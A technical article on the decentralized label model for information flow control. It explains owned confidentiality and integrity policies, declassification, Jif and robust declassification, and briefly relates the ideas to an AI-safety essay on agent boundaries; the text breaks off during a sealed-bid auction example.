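# Decentralized labels: information policies owned by mutually distrusting agents

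## Before 1997: controlling where information goes, and what an agent's boundary is

The decentralized label model is a method for controlling how information spreads through a computer system whose users do not trust one another. Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov, computer scientists at MIT, proposed it in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (1997). In their model, every piece of data carries a set of policies on who may read it, and each policy has an owner, who can relax that policy but not anyone else's. The model is part of information flow control, a branch of computer security that grew out of military computing in the late 1960s and 1970s. More recently, people working on AI safety have reached a related idea by a different route. They describe an agent as having a boundary and ask what may cross it.

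A principal in such a system is any entity with its own security interests, whether a person, a group, a role such as "manager", or a software agent.

### Access control ends at the first reader

Myers and Liskov give an everyday example in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, a longer account from 2000. Bob is preparing his tax return. He keeps his figures in a spreadsheet he trusts, and he wants to send them to WebTax, a program he does not trust, to work out the final form. The firm that distributes WebTax also has a secret, a proprietary database that might contain its methods for minimizing tax.

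Most computers would protect Bob's figures by access control. The owner of a file decides who may open it, and the system checks every attempt against that decision. But WebTax has to read the figures to prepare Bob's tax form, so Bob must grant it access. Access control does not restrict what WebTax does with the figures after reading them, so WebTax can copy them into a file of its own and let anyone open it. Sandhu (1996), in *Access Control*, calls this an inherent weakness of owner-based control, since the owner of the original does not control access to the copy. A Trojan horse, a program that does something useful while secretly leaking data, can make such copies without the knowledge of the person running it. The copies remain even if Bob later revokes WebTax's access.

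Paper documents had less of this problem. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981), a review for the US Naval Research Laboratory, compares a computer with a safe and a pencil. The safe and the pencil are passive, and a pencil cannot leak a document unless the person holding it cooperates. But the user of a program usually didn't write it, and its author may have designed it to keep a copy of whatever it displays.

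Landwehr reports a 1976 result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman that no general procedure can tell, from a starting set of permissions and a set of rules for changing them, whether a given right will ever appear in a given place.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information flow control attaches the restriction to the data instead of the file. Bob's figures carry a label that specifies where they may go, and everything WebTax computes from them inherits the restriction. WebTax may use the figures in any calculation, but it may not send the result anywhere with a weaker label.

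For that the system must be able to tell which of two labels is the more restrictive. The first ordering came from the armed forces. Landwehr describes four levels of sensitivity (unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret) and, alongside them, compartments for particular subjects, such as NUCLEAR. A label is a pair, one level and one set of compartments, and the rule for comparing two of them is

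(a, c) ≥ (b, d) if and only if a ≥ b and c ⊇ d.

"Secret, NUCLEAR" is more restrictive than "confidential, NUCLEAR". Some pairs of labels have no order. "Top secret" with no compartment and "secret, NUCLEAR" each restrict something that the other does not, so data may not flow between them in either direction.

In the early 1970s Bell and LaPadula, working at the MITRE Corporation for the US Air Force, built this ordering into a model with two main rules. Nobody may read data above their own clearance ("no read up"), and nobody may move data to a lower classification ("no write down"). Access control lacks the second rule, which prevents a program that has read secret data from putting it in an unclassified file, whatever the program's author intended.

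Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, kept the structure but dropped the military content. Her model has a finite set of security classes, a relation A → B, meaning that information in class A may flow into class B, and an operator ⊕ that gives the class of anything computed from two others. She argued that consistency largely determines how these behave. If A → B and B → C, then A → C must hold, because otherwise a program could do in two steps what the rules forbid in one. The inputs must be able to flow into the class of the result, because a program that may compute c := a + b can set b to zero and copy a. The class of the result must be no more restrictive than that requires, since any place that may receive both inputs could combine them itself. The operator is therefore a least upper bound, or join, which is the least restrictive class that enforces the restrictions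 on both inputs. A finite set of classes with this kind of ordering, a lowest class and a join for every pair is called a lattice.

One of Denning's examples is a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. A value computed from somebody's medical and financial records may go only to places marked for both. In the tax return example, the join puts both Bob's mark and the firm's on the final form, because the program computed the form from secrets belonging to both.

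Data can also leak without being copied. Denning considers the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0", where b starts out nonzero. Anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. WebTax could leak information about Bob's income the same way, by changing a public file only if his income passes a certain figure. Denning calls this an implicit flow. To catch it, a system has to apply the condition's label to everything the condition could have changed.

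What would it mean for every such leak to be absent? Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the definition that most later work starts from. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second can see. The test is to take any sequence w of commands, strike out every command that came from the group G, and run the rest. If each user u in the other group sees the same output both times, written

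w<sub>u</sub> = p<sub>G</sub>(w)<sub>u</sub>,

where p<sub>G</sub> does the striking out, then G does not interfere with that group. For a program, noninterference means that secret inputs make no difference to public outputs. It is a demanding standard, though it has a gap that Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged. They set aside the case of someone who infers forbidden information from information they have every right to see. Landwehr mentions how easily this happens with databases that release only counts and averages, where a few well-chosen queries can expose a single person's record.

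### Declassification and the program everyone must trust

Hardly any useful program satisfies noninterference. A login screen that rejects a wrong password reveals something about the right one. Bob's tax form reveals a little about the firm's database, and a customer who submitted enough returns might reconstruct some of it. Myers and Liskov suggest that the firm could accept this if it charged more per form than the leaked information was worth. Someone has to judge whether a leak is acceptable and, if it is, weaken the label on the data, which is called declassification.

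Without declassification, labels can only become more restrictive. An early example was ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system built by the System Development Corporation in the late 1960s and used at several sites in the Pentagon. It gave each new file the highest level of any file the user's job had opened since log-in, and the compartments of all those files. If an analyst opened a top secret file in the morning and stayed logged in, a memo about parking that she wrote in the afternoon would be marked top secret. Later writers used the term label creep for this effect, in which labels grow more restrictive as computation goes on, until hardly anyone can use the data. Landwehr considered it a security risk as well as a nuisance, because people who routinely overclassify will also routinely downgrade, which makes a mistaken or malicious downgrade harder to notice.

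In Bell and LaPadula's model, all downgrading goes through trusted subjects, which are programs exempt from "no write down" because someone has decided to rely on them. Landwehr complains that the model offers little guidance on which programs deserve the exemption, so designers must either accept severe limits on what their system can do or rely heavily on trusted code. Goguen and Meseguer consider it "unnecessarily dangerous" to give any subsystem unrestricted use of a system's resources, and want a precise policy for each subsystem. Myers and Liskov object more basically that a trusted subject holds the authority of a principal whom everybody trusts and works outside the model, so the rules that govern all other flows don't cover the most sensitive ones.

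The arrangement is coherent in an army, where one authority classifies the documents, clears the people and picks the trusted programs, and the law punishes those who mishandle secrets. Sandhu observes that most classical thinking about security concerned a single organization, but Bob and the tax firm are separate parties.

Denning's lattice can represent their situation with one compartment for Bob's secrets, one for the firm's, and the finished form in both. That label is correct, but neither Bob nor the firm can read the form, because each lacks clearance for the other's compartment. Some trusted program has to remove a mark. If the firm runs that program, it can also remove Bob's mark, so Bob has to trust WebTax again. If Bob runs it, he can declassify the whole database. If a third party runs it, both Bob and the firm have to trust that party, and on a larger system so does every other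 customer and supplier. Myers and Liskov conclude that where authority is decentralized, it makes no sense to assume a universally trusted principal or a single classification of a piece of data that everyone agrees on.

The lattice itself seems to withstand this objection, but the privilege of removing a mark does not, because it is undivided.

### Owners who could not release

The US military already had a practice closer to what Bob needs. Some documents carry the caveat "Originator Controlled", or ORCON, which means that whoever produced the document must approve any further distribution. No clearance corresponds to this caveat, because it depends on authorship, which levels and compartments do not record. *A Model of Owner Controlled, Full-Provenance, Non-Persistent, High-Availability Information Sharing* (Peisert, Bishop and Talbot, 2017) describes how, without such control, each person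 who passes along information under multilevel labels has to act as a declassification authority.

In *Beyond the pale of MAC and DAC*, McCollum, Messing and Notargiacomo (1990) set out to automate controls of this kind. (MAC is mandatory access control, the military rules described above, and DAC is discretionary access control, the owner-based permissions.) Under their owner-retained access control, or ORAC, anyone who has received data needs the owner's consent to give others access. Myers and Liskov see several similarities between ORAC and their own model, and report that ORAC's policies have owners and that its labels are joined as computation proceeds. WebTax's output would therefore carry both Bob's policy and the firm's, each under its owner's name, which is an advance on compartments because they have no owners.

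But by the same account, an ORAC owner could not add readers to a policy, and the model had no declassification. Even if the firm looked at the finished form and judged the leak harmless, it had no way to let Bob read it. Labels gradually became more restrictive, as they had on ADEPT-50. ORAC also tried to merge policies that had the same owner, and so lost some of the lattice properties that Denning had derived. Its labels changed while programs ran, which made it hard to check a program for leaks beforehand.

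### An agent's boundary

In the AI safety literature, the LessWrong essay *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* describes an agent's boundary, or membrane, as whatever separates its inside from its surroundings and carries influence between them. Its first example is a bacterium, which survives only as long as its membrane does. Similarly, a nation has borders, and a human mind filters what comes in and goes out. The essay proposes that much of what we mean by an agent's safety may be a matter of keeping its boundary intact.

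A boundary can fail through infiltration, when information or influence gets in without passing through the boundary in the normal way, or through exfiltration, when information gets out like that, as in a loss of privacy or, at the extreme, mind-reading. In the discussion below the essay, one respondent argues that ordinary speech does not pierce a listener's boundary, even if it distracts them, because it arrives in the normal way, through the senses. A sound that caused damage would pierce it. The same respondent is less sure about advertising and calls it a weak point of the concept. Another commenter compares a cell that lets in a virus with a cell that lets in nutrients, and cannot find what separates the two cases without referring to what the cell prefers.

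Security engineers would recognize both directions. Exfiltration is close to the leak that Bob fears from WebTax. Infiltration is roughly a failure of integrity, the protection of data against bad influences, and Biba showed in 1977 that the same flow controls, applied in reverse, can enforce integrity. The virus puzzle is also familiar, since a label specifies which crossings are acceptable, and somebody has to decide that. In the early lattice models, a central authority decided for everyone. Can each of many agents instead set the policy on its own boundary, when some of the information they handle, like Bob's tax form, comes from inside more than one of them?

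## 1997–2000: labels in which every policy has an owner

Myers and Liskov divided the privilege of removing marks by giving every mark an owner. Each policy in a label names one owner and the readers that owner permits. All the policies on a piece of data apply at once.

### Who can read what

A policy has the form "owner: readers", and semicolons separate the policies in a label. Take the label

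{o<sub>1</sub>: r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub>; o<sub>2</sub>: r<sub>2</sub>, r<sub>3</sub>}.

Here o<sub>1</sub> permits r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> to read the data, while o<sub>2</sub> permits r<sub>2</sub> and r<sub>3</sub>. Every policy must permit a principal before it can read the data, so only r<sub>2</sub> can. The owners can't read it either, because neither is on the other's list. A principal that owns no policy in a label places no restriction on who can read the data, so data with the empty label { } is public.

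A label that stored only the two owners and the one reader they agree on would keep out the same people, but it would not record which owner excluded whom. If one owner then admitted another reader, the label could not show whether the other owner also had to agree. With the full label, if o<sub>1</sub> admits r<sub>3</sub>, r<sub>3</sub> can read the data at once because o<sub>2</sub> already allows it. If o<sub>1</sub> instead admits a new principal r<sub>4</sub>, r<sub>4</sub> cannot read the data until o<sub>2</sub> agrees.

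### Acting for another principal

A principal p can act for a principal q, written p ≽ q. Then p has all of q's powers, so it can read whatever q can read and release whatever q can release. Every principal acts for itself, and the relation is transitive, so if p acts for q and q acts for s, then p acts for s.

Myers and Liskov use this relation to represent groups and roles. In their example, Amy and Bob each act for a principal called "group", so they can read anything that lists the group as a reader and control anything the group owns. A "manager" principal acts for both of them, and Carl acts for the manager. Carl also acts for a separate role, "doctor", and can avoid accidentally mixing data from his two jobs by using one role at a time. The reading rule therefore changes slightly, so that a user may read data if, for each policy in its label, the user acts for at least one of the listed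 readers.

Adding the link p ≽ q requires q's authority but not p's, since the link only gives p more power. No central body has to approve such links, which matters in a system whose members don't trust one another.

The acts-for relation is coarse, though, because every member who can read the group's data can also make it public. In his doctoral thesis, *Mostly-Static Decentralized Information Flow Control*, Myers (1999) calls this unsatisfactory and splits the relation into narrower ones. Bob might only "read for" the group, while Amy, its administrator, can still act for it fully and declassify its data. This needs no new theory of labels, because Myers replaces each principal with three, one for each role it can have in a policy (owner, reader or writer), and connects them with ordinary acts-for links. Bob then acts for the group as reader but not for the group as owner. Myers leaves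 open who may change these links, and later authors showed how one principal's delegation can expose another's data.

### Changes that need nobody's permission

In this model each variable in a program has a fixed label. A value copied into a variable takes on the variable's label, so every assignment is also a relabeling. If the new label is at least as restrictive as the old one, no owner has to agree to the change. Myers and Liskov list four elementary changes that are safe in this sense:

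- Remove a reader.
- Add a policy. The earlier policies still apply.
- Add a reader who acts for an existing reader. The new reader could read the data anyway.
- Replace an owner with a principal who acts for that owner. Relaxing the policy now takes the authority of the more powerful principal, where the authority of the weaker one used to be enough.

In his thesis, Myers counts every owner as a reader of its own policy, so he includes a fifth, adding a reader who acts for the owner.

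He uses the example of a health maintenance organization to motivate the changes that depend on acts-for. A patient's record carries the policy {patient A: patient A, doctors}, and doctor B acts for the group of doctors. If the rules compared only the names in the lists, doctor B could not read his own report once it drew on that record, because "doctor B" does not appear there. The doctor's screen raises a similar difficulty, because the patient does not know about it. The screen has the label {HMO records: doctor B}, by which the record-keeping office certifies that only doctor B reads from it. The office acts for the patient, so it can replace the patient as owner, and the data may go to the screen based on the office's certification.

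### The complete relabeling rule

A compiler checking a program needs to know whether some chain of safe changes leads from one label to another. It can find out without searching for the chain. Write o(I) for the owner of a policy I, and R(I) for all the principals that act for at least one of its listed readers. Then

L<sub>1</sub> ⊑ L<sub>2</sub> if and only if, for every policy I in L<sub>1</sub>, some policy J in L<sub>2</sub> covers I;

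J covers I if and only if o(J) ≽ o(I) and R(J) ⊆ R(I).

The symbol ⊑ means "is at most as restrictive as". For each old policy, there must be a single new policy whose owner acts for the old owner and whose readers are a subset of the old readers. For example, data labeled {bob: amy, bob} may move to a variable labeled {bob: bob; amy: carl}, because Bob's new policy has the same owner and fewer readers, and Amy's extra policy can only restrict the data further.

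Why must a single policy do the covering? Two new policies might between them exclude everyone whom the old one excluded, and that would seem to be enough. Myers gives a case in which it isn't. A piece of data carries the label

{doctors: patient A; doctor B: patient A, patient B},

and a program tries to move it to a variable labeled

{doctors: staff, patient A; doctor B: patient A, patient B}.

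The doctors' policy now allows the staff to read the data, but doctor B's policy still excludes them, so nobody new can read it yet. Then patient B joins the staff and therefore acts for the principal "staff". Patient B can now read the data, because the new doctors' policy allows staff members and doctor B's policy already allowed patient B. Under the original label, the doctors' policy would still have excluded patient B.

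The same thing can happen whenever no single policy covers the old one. Each candidate then admits at least one principal that the old policy excluded, and somebody may later create a principal that acts for all of them. Every candidate would admit this new principal, but the old policy would not.

The compiler checks labels before the program runs, when only part of the principal hierarchy is available. Myers proved that the rule is sound and complete under this condition, meaning that it permits a relabeling if and only if the relabeling is safe in every hierarchy that contains the links already established. The proof does not cover links that are later withdrawn, which Myers and Liskov assume happens rarely.

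### Data computed from several sources

When a program combines two values, the result has to satisfy every policy on both. The join is therefore just the union of the two sets of policies:

L<sub>1</sub> ⊔ L<sub>2</sub> = L<sub>1</sub> ∪ L<sub>2</sub>.

The compiler can drop any policy that another one covers. The join of {amy: bob} and {amy: bob, carl}, for example, simplifies to {amy: bob}.

In the original 1997 definition, Myers and Liskov gave each owner one list of readers per label and formed the join by intersecting the lists. The join of {a: b} and {a: c} would then be {a: }, with no readers. Taking the union instead keeps both policies, {a: b; a: c}, so anyone who acts for both b and c can still read the data. Myers shows that labels must allow such repeated owners for the join always to exist. Suppose that only one other principal, a′, acts for a. Without repeated owners, the candidates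 for the join include {a: }, {a: b; a′: c} and {a′: b; a: c}. None of these is the least restrictive, because no permitted relabeling leads from any of them to another. The first version had much the same flaw as ORAC, which also merged policies with a common owner.

Policies in a join also stay independent. If L<sub>1</sub> may become L<sub>2</sub>, then L<sub>1</sub> ⊔ L<sub>3</sub> may become L<sub>2</sub> ⊔ L<sub>3</sub> for any L<sub>3</sub>. An owner can therefore lift its own restriction on a joint result without knowing who else has a policy on it.

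### Declassification by owners

A running program has an authority, the set of principals on whose behalf it may act. This set may be empty. A program with p's authority can make a copy of some data on which p's policies have more readers, or on which they are absent altogether. The rule is that

L<sub>1</sub> may be declassified to L<sub>2</sub> if L<sub>1</sub> ⊑ L<sub>2</sub> ⊔ L<sub>A</sub>,

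where L<sub>A</sub> contains the policy {p: } for each principal p in the program's authority. Since {p: } has no readers, it covers any policy that p owns. Adding L<sub>A</sub> on the right thus exempts p's policies from the check, while every other policy still needs one in L<sub>2</sub> that covers it.

A program with o<sub>1</sub>'s authority can reduce the earlier label {o<sub>1</sub>: r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub>; o<sub>2</sub>: r<sub>2</sub>, r<sub>3</sub>} to {o<sub>2</sub>: r<sub>2</sub>, r<sub>3</sub>}, and r<sub>3</sub> can then read the copy. The program cannot reduce the label to {o<sub>1</sub>: r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub>}, because nothing on the right-hand side would cover o<sub>2</sub>'s policy. If o<sub>1</sub> acts for o<sub>2</sub>, however, the program can make this reduction, because {o<sub>1</sub>: } then covers o<sub>2</sub>'s policies too.

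The rule determines who may release data, but not whether they should. Myers and Liskov leave that judgment outside the model and point to information theory for ways to bound how much information a release reveals.

### The tax form, step by step

In the tax example, the firm that supplies WebTax is a principal called Preparer. The data passes through the following labels.

| Data | Label | Who can read it |
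|---|---|---|
| Bob's tax data | {Bob: Bob} | Bob |
| The firm's database | {Preparer: Preparer} | the firm |
| Intermediate results | {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer} | nobody |
| The finished form, before release | {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer} | nobody |
| The finished form, after release | {Bob: Bob} | Bob |

Bob trusts his spreadsheet, which runs with his authority. It passes his figures to WebTax, which runs with the firm's authority. WebTax may compute with the figures even though the firm isn't allowed to read them. In this model, information leaks only when it leaves the system through an output channel, such as a screen or a network connection. Each channel has a label, and the label of an open network connection is { }. WebTax cannot send Bob's figures over that connection, because no policy in { } covers Bob's policy.

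When WebTax combines the figures with the database, the result carries both policies. Each admits only its own owner, so neither Bob nor the firm can read it. To release the finished form, WebTax removes the firm's policy. The check is whether

{Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer} ⊑ {Bob: Bob} ⊔ {Preparer: }.

Bob's policy covers itself and {Preparer: } covers the firm's policy, so the check allows the release and Bob can read his form. The check would have failed if WebTax had tried to remove Bob's policy. A malicious WebTax could not publish Bob's income, though it could still give him a wrong form.

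The firm can confine its authority to a small routine in WebTax that performs the final release, so that an error elsewhere in the program cannot expose the database. Myers warns that this routine must not be open to other callers, since Bob or someone else might use it to declassify more of the firm's data. Both parties also have to trust the machine, an assumption that later systems tried to relax. If WebTax ran on a computer under Bob's full control, he could copy the database.

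This improves on compartments because neither side has to trust the other, or any third party, with the power to remove its mark.

### Two cases where ownership is less tidy

The 1997 paper has two further examples, in which the owners' control is harder to maintain. One is a medical study. A patient's history starts with the label {patient: patient, hospital}. A program called the data extractor, which has the patient's authority, removes names and other identifying details and replaces the patient's policy with {researchers: patient, researchers}. The researchers then add the supplier of a statistics package as a reader. The package has its own confidential database, so the results carry policies from both the researchers and the supplier, and only the supplier can read them. The supplier removes its policy, which lets the researchers see the results. Finally, the researchers remove their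 own policy and publish.

All four releases follow the rules, but the patient stopped being an owner at the first and has no say in the last. By then, the patient's protection depends on the extractor's work and the size of the study. Myers and Liskov consider publication acceptable as long as there are too many patients for anyone to recover one person's data from the results.

The other example is a bank. Each customer's account has the label {customer: bank, customer}, so the bank can read it but cannot pass it on. The bank's record of its total assets has the label {bank: bank}. Every deposit changes the total, so without declassification the total would accumulate a policy from each customer, and the bank would need every customer's consent to show it to an auditor. Myers and Liskov solve this with a "totaller", a small program that holds the authority of both the bank and the customer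 and declassifies the amount of each transaction. They suggest it might be a certified, industry-standard component, or part of an audit facility outside the bank's control.

The bank therefore relies again on a program that everybody trusts, although its job is much narrower than that of a trusted subject in the military models. The bank probably cannot avoid this, because releasing a figure derived from thousands of owners' data requires either separate consent from each owner or something to which all of them have delegated authority. Later researchers studying group ownership and joint release looked for options in between.

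### Policies about writers

An integrity policy also has an owner, but it lists writers instead of readers. The policy {o: w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub>} is a guarantee from o that only w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> have affected the data. A variable with that label can accept a value labeled {o: w<sub>1</sub>}, but not one labeled {o: w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>3</sub>} unless w<sub>3</sub> acts for one of the permitted writers. An empty integrity label offers no guarantee, so data that carries it is fit only for uses where integrity doesn't matter.

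For integrity labels, the safe changes are the reverse of those for confidentiality labels. Anyone may add a writer or drop a guarantee, because either change makes the data look less trustworthy. Removing a writer or adding a guarantee makes the data look more trustworthy than its history shows, so it requires the authority of the policy's owner. Researchers later called this endorsement. Programs need integrity labels too, because a routine described as adding two numbers might compute something else.

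When two parties' data is combined, both parties' confidentiality policies still apply to the result, but an integrity guarantee holds only if both inputs support it. Under the definitions in Myers's thesis, if only Bob vouches for one value and only the firm vouches for another, nobody vouches for the combined result unless one of them acts for the other. Someone has to endorse the result before anyone with integrity requirements can use it.

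### Checking programs in Jif

Myers built the model into an extension of Java that he first called JFlow and later Jif. A programmer writes labels next to the types of variables. For example, int{p: p} is an integer that p owns and only p can read. The compiler infers many of the remaining labels and rejects programs that break the rules.

Most of the checking has to happen before the program runs because of the implicit flows that Denning described. Suppose b is secret, x is public and starts at 0, and the program contains the statement "if b then x := 1". A run-time monitor could stop the program at the forbidden assignment, but the program would then stop when b is true and continue when b is false, which reveals b. Compile-time checking avoids this leak because the compiler's errors depend only on the program's code.

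Jif's compiler handles this by attaching a program-counter label to every statement, which represents what somebody could learn from knowing that the statement was executed. Inside the "if" above, the program-counter label includes the label of b, so the assignment is legal only if x is at least as restricted as b. After the "if" finishes normally, the label returns to its previous value. A system that tracked labels per process, as many military systems did, would have treated everything the program did afterward as tainted by b.

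A few checks still take place at run time. A program can test whether one principal acts for another, and the compiler relies on the answer only within the block of code that the test guards. Declassification also requires the program to hold the owner's authority. Myers and Liskov illustrate this with a password-checking routine. Its yes-or-no answer depends on the password file, which belongs to the principal "root", so the answer starts out with root's policy and the caller cannot see it. The routine uses root's authority to declassify the answer. Each attempt leaks far less than one bit about the passwords if they are hard to guess. Apart from that declassification, the program needed only two annotations beyond ordinary Java.

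### What the model guarantees, and to whom

Noninterference cannot hold in general for a system that permits declassification, so Myers and Liskov claim it separately for each principal. If a principal p does not lend its authority to any running code, then noninterference holds relative to p. This means that if we consider only the policies owned by p and by principals who act for p, data that those policies keep from an observer does not affect what the observer sees.

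The condition is strict because code that runs with the authority of someone who acts for p also has p's authority. Neither party in the tax example satisfies it for the whole system, because Bob lends his authority to the spreadsheet and the firm lends its own to part of WebTax. They get the weaker assurance that their secrets can affect a less restricted output only if a declassification occurs along the way. In practice, each party has to inspect only the code to which it has lent its authority.

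In 2000, Jif's guarantee of noninterference was still partly a design goal. Myers had proved the relabeling rule correct, but objects, inheritance and some other features of Jif had so far prevented a proof for the whole language. The guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through timing. In a program with several threads, one thread can learn a secret from how long another takes, so Jif excluded such programs.

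The ordering of labels depends on the principal, because principals differ in what they can declassify. Without declassification, all principals share one order, with { } at the bottom and data that nobody can read at the top. (Strictly, this order is a lattice only if we treat equivalent labels, such as those that differ by a redundant policy, as the same.) But the firm can also declassify data from {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer} to {Bob: Bob}, so these two labels are interchangeable for the firm. For Bob, {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer} and {Preparer: Preparer} are interchangeable. Myers and Liskov write that each principal "effectively sees a somewhat different lattice of labels", whereas the military models had one lattice, which a trusted subject could ignore.

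A principal can set up its own classification scheme. Myers describes a user who creates three principals called "unclassified", "classified" and "secret", with "secret" acting for "classified" and "classified" acting for "unclassified". The user marks each piece of data as readable by one of the three, and gives other people clearance by letting them act for the principal at the level they need. Other users don't have to adopt the scheme or agree on what counts as secret.

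### Owned policies in general

Owners can also set policies other than lists of readers and writers. Chen and Chong (2004), in *Owned Policies for Information Security*, generalized the idea to any restriction on the use of a piece of information that its owner wants a system to enforce. They call this an owned policy, and name access control and software licensing as applications besides information flow. In their framework, the relationships between policies may still depend on facts that change before or while a program runs, which is what made the relabeling rule difficult. They show that one can reason about owned policies in advance with partial knowledge of those facts, and give tractability results for inferring policies that nobody has written down.

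*First-Order Logic for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2020) proposes a logic without built-in owners. It describes ownership in the Myers–Liskov model as a way of specifying who may authorize exceptions to a policy, and its own logic does not allow specific exceptions.

The original model also assumes one hierarchy of principals, though different people may control different parts of it. Two organizations will normally have a hierarchy each, and must translate labels when data passes between them. Myers and Liskov had noticed that careless labeling at the two ends of a channel could let data lose its restrictions on a round trip. *Secure Information Flow Connections* (Bhardwaj and Prasad, 2020) gives conditions that prevent this, using the example of a university and an affiliated college, each with its own staff and rules. Each translation must preserve the order of the principals. A principal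 translated to the other organization and back must also return as itself or as someone who acts for it, so that no restriction is weaker after the trip, and further trips must not keep making the restrictions tighter.

If the two organizations can agree on such a translation for their principals, they can translate labels by replacing each owner and reader. Bhardwaj and Prasad proved that the resulting label translation meets the same conditions. The declassification rule also remains safe between the organizations as long as both hierarchies stay fixed and a program's authority in one organization corresponds to its counterpart's authority in the other. Each organization can often add new security classes without renegotiating, if the part of the structure they use to exchange data stays the same.

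## 2001–2017: keeping others from steering an owner's release

Under the declassification rule, only code that holds an owner's authority can relax that owner's policies, but the rule places no limit on who can influence that code. Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, give the example of a service that must keep some new data confidential until an embargo ends. The service has the authority to declassify the data, and does so when it receives a request whose time is after the end of the embargo. But if the requester supplies that time, they can enter a date after the embargo and get the data early.

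An outsider may also be able to choose which information a program releases. *Declassification*, a survey of the field by Sabelfeld and Sands, describes a policy that lets a program log up to four digits of a credit card number with each purchase. An attacker who controls which digits the program reveals can choose different ones each time and collect the whole number.

The password routine that Myers and Liskov used to illustrate declassification can go wrong in a similar way. If an attacker gets the routine to treat some other secret as the stored password, the routine will use its legitimate authority to reveal whether a guess matches that secret. This kind of attack is called laundering.

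Zdancewic (2007), in *Research Statement*, concludes that checking a program's authority "is not robust in the presence of untrusted information".

### Robust declassification

In 2001, Zdancewic and Myers proposed robust declassification as a remedy. They compared a passive attacker, who only observes the system, with an active one, who also changes any data and code within reach. Declassification is robust if the active attacker learns no more about the secrets than the passive one. An owner can then judge a program by what it releases when nobody interferes, without considering every possible attack.

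The 2001 definition applied to abstract state machines. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic (2006), in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, turned it into a condition on programs that a compiler can check. They treat a program as trusted code c with holes in it, where the attacker may insert code. Take two initial memories, M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub>, that differ only in their secrets. The program is robust if, for any two attacks a and a′,

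if c[a] looks the same to the attacker on M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub>, then so does c[a′].

If one attack could distinguish two secrets that another could not, the attacker's choice of attack would affect what the program reveals. The code an attacker inserts may not contain declassifications. The definition also makes an allowance for attack code that may run forever and so reveal less to the attacker than doing nothing would.

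The program "if x then y := declassify(z)", where z is secret and y is public, violates noninterference by design. An attacker who can set x decides whether z is released, and one who can copy another secret into z decides what is released. The program is robust if the attacker can do neither.

To keep an attacker from steering a release, Myers and colleagues require that the attacker has influenced neither the data a program declassifies nor the decision to declassify it. They check this by requiring high integrity for both the data and the program-counter label, which records what influenced the decision. Zdancewic's earlier rule checked only the program-counter label, so it would have accepted a program in which the attacker selects one of two secrets and trusted code then declassifies the selection.

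Under robustness, any leak counts as intended unless an active attacker can affect it, as Sabelfeld and Sands observe. A version of WebTax that published the firm's entire database every night, unprompted, would be robust even though the release would be unwise. Robustness therefore adds to the ownership rule but cannot replace it.

### When anyone may be the attacker

These definitions assume a single attacker with known powers, but Bob and the tax firm are each a possible attacker from the other's point of view. Chong and Myers (2006), in *Decentralized Robustness*, therefore define robustness separately for each pair of principals, p and q, where q is the attacker and p's beliefs determine what q can read and influence. A program is robust against all attackers if it is robust for every such pair.

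In their notation, o → r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>n</sub> is a confidentiality policy and o ← w<sub>1</sub>, …, w<sub>n</sub> is an integrity policy, each with owner o. The readers of a policy, according to p, are

readers(p, o → r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>n</sub>) = every q that acts for o or for some r<sub>i</sub>, if o ≽ p;

readers(p, o → r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>n</sub>) = all principals, otherwise.

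Thus p recognizes a policy only if its owner acts for p. If a label L contains several confidentiality policies that must all hold, p's reader set for the whole label, readers(p, L), is the intersection of the policies' reader sets.

The set writers(p, L) contains the principals that p believes may have influenced the data. Its definition for a single integrity policy has the same form, with writers in place of readers. If nobody who acts for p vouches for the data, p assumes that anyone could have influenced it.

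For example, suppose a piece of data has the confidentiality policy Alice → Bob, Chuck, and none of these people act for one another. Alice believes that only she, Bob and Chuck may read the data. Bob gives Alice's policy no weight and has no policy of his own on the data, so as far as he is concerned everyone may read it.

Now suppose a program declassifies data from label L<sub>from</sub> to label L<sub>to</sub>, and let pc be the program-counter label at that point. Chong and Myers require that, for every p and for every q in readers(p, L<sub>to</sub>),

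q ∈ readers(p, L<sub>from</sub>), or else q ∉ writers(p, pc) and q ∉ writers(p, L<sub>from</sub>).

Anyone who becomes able to read the data must not have influenced the data or the decision to release it. This must hold in every principal's view.

A compiler can't check this condition directly. It would have to show that q is not a writer, but an acts-for link that it doesn't know about might let q act for one of the writers. Chong and Myers get around this with an operator, writersToReaders, that replaces each integrity policy o ← w<sub>1</sub>, …, w<sub>n</sub> with the confidentiality policy o → w<sub>1</sub>, …, w<sub>n</sub>. Anyone who could have influenced the original data can read data with the converted label. The compiler then checks two ordinary relabelings, which it can do without knowing every link:

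L<sub>from</sub> ⊑ L<sub>to</sub> ⊔ writersToReaders(pc)

L<sub>from</sub> ⊑ L<sub>to</sub> ⊔ writersToReaders(L<sub>from</sub>)

To see why this is enough, suppose p believes that q can read the data after the release and influenced the decision to release it. Then q is a reader of both L<sub>to</sub> and writersToReaders(pc), and therefore of their join. By the first constraint, L<sub>from</sub> is no more restrictive than that join, so q could already read the data before the release. The second constraint gives the same result for anyone who influenced the data itself.

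### The auction

Chong and Myers apply this to a Vickrey auction, in which bids are sealed and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Alice (A) and Bob (B) bid in ten auctions in a row, run by an auctioneer (au). None of the three acts for another. In each round, the program collects both bids, declassifies them and computes the winner.

Alice worries that Bob might get the program to open her bid before he has submitted his own, which would let him always win with the lowest bid that beats hers. She also worries that he might change what is stored as her bid, so that the program publishes her credit card number or her bid for the next item. In either case, the program would be using a declassification that Alice had agreed to. Bob has the same worries about Alice.

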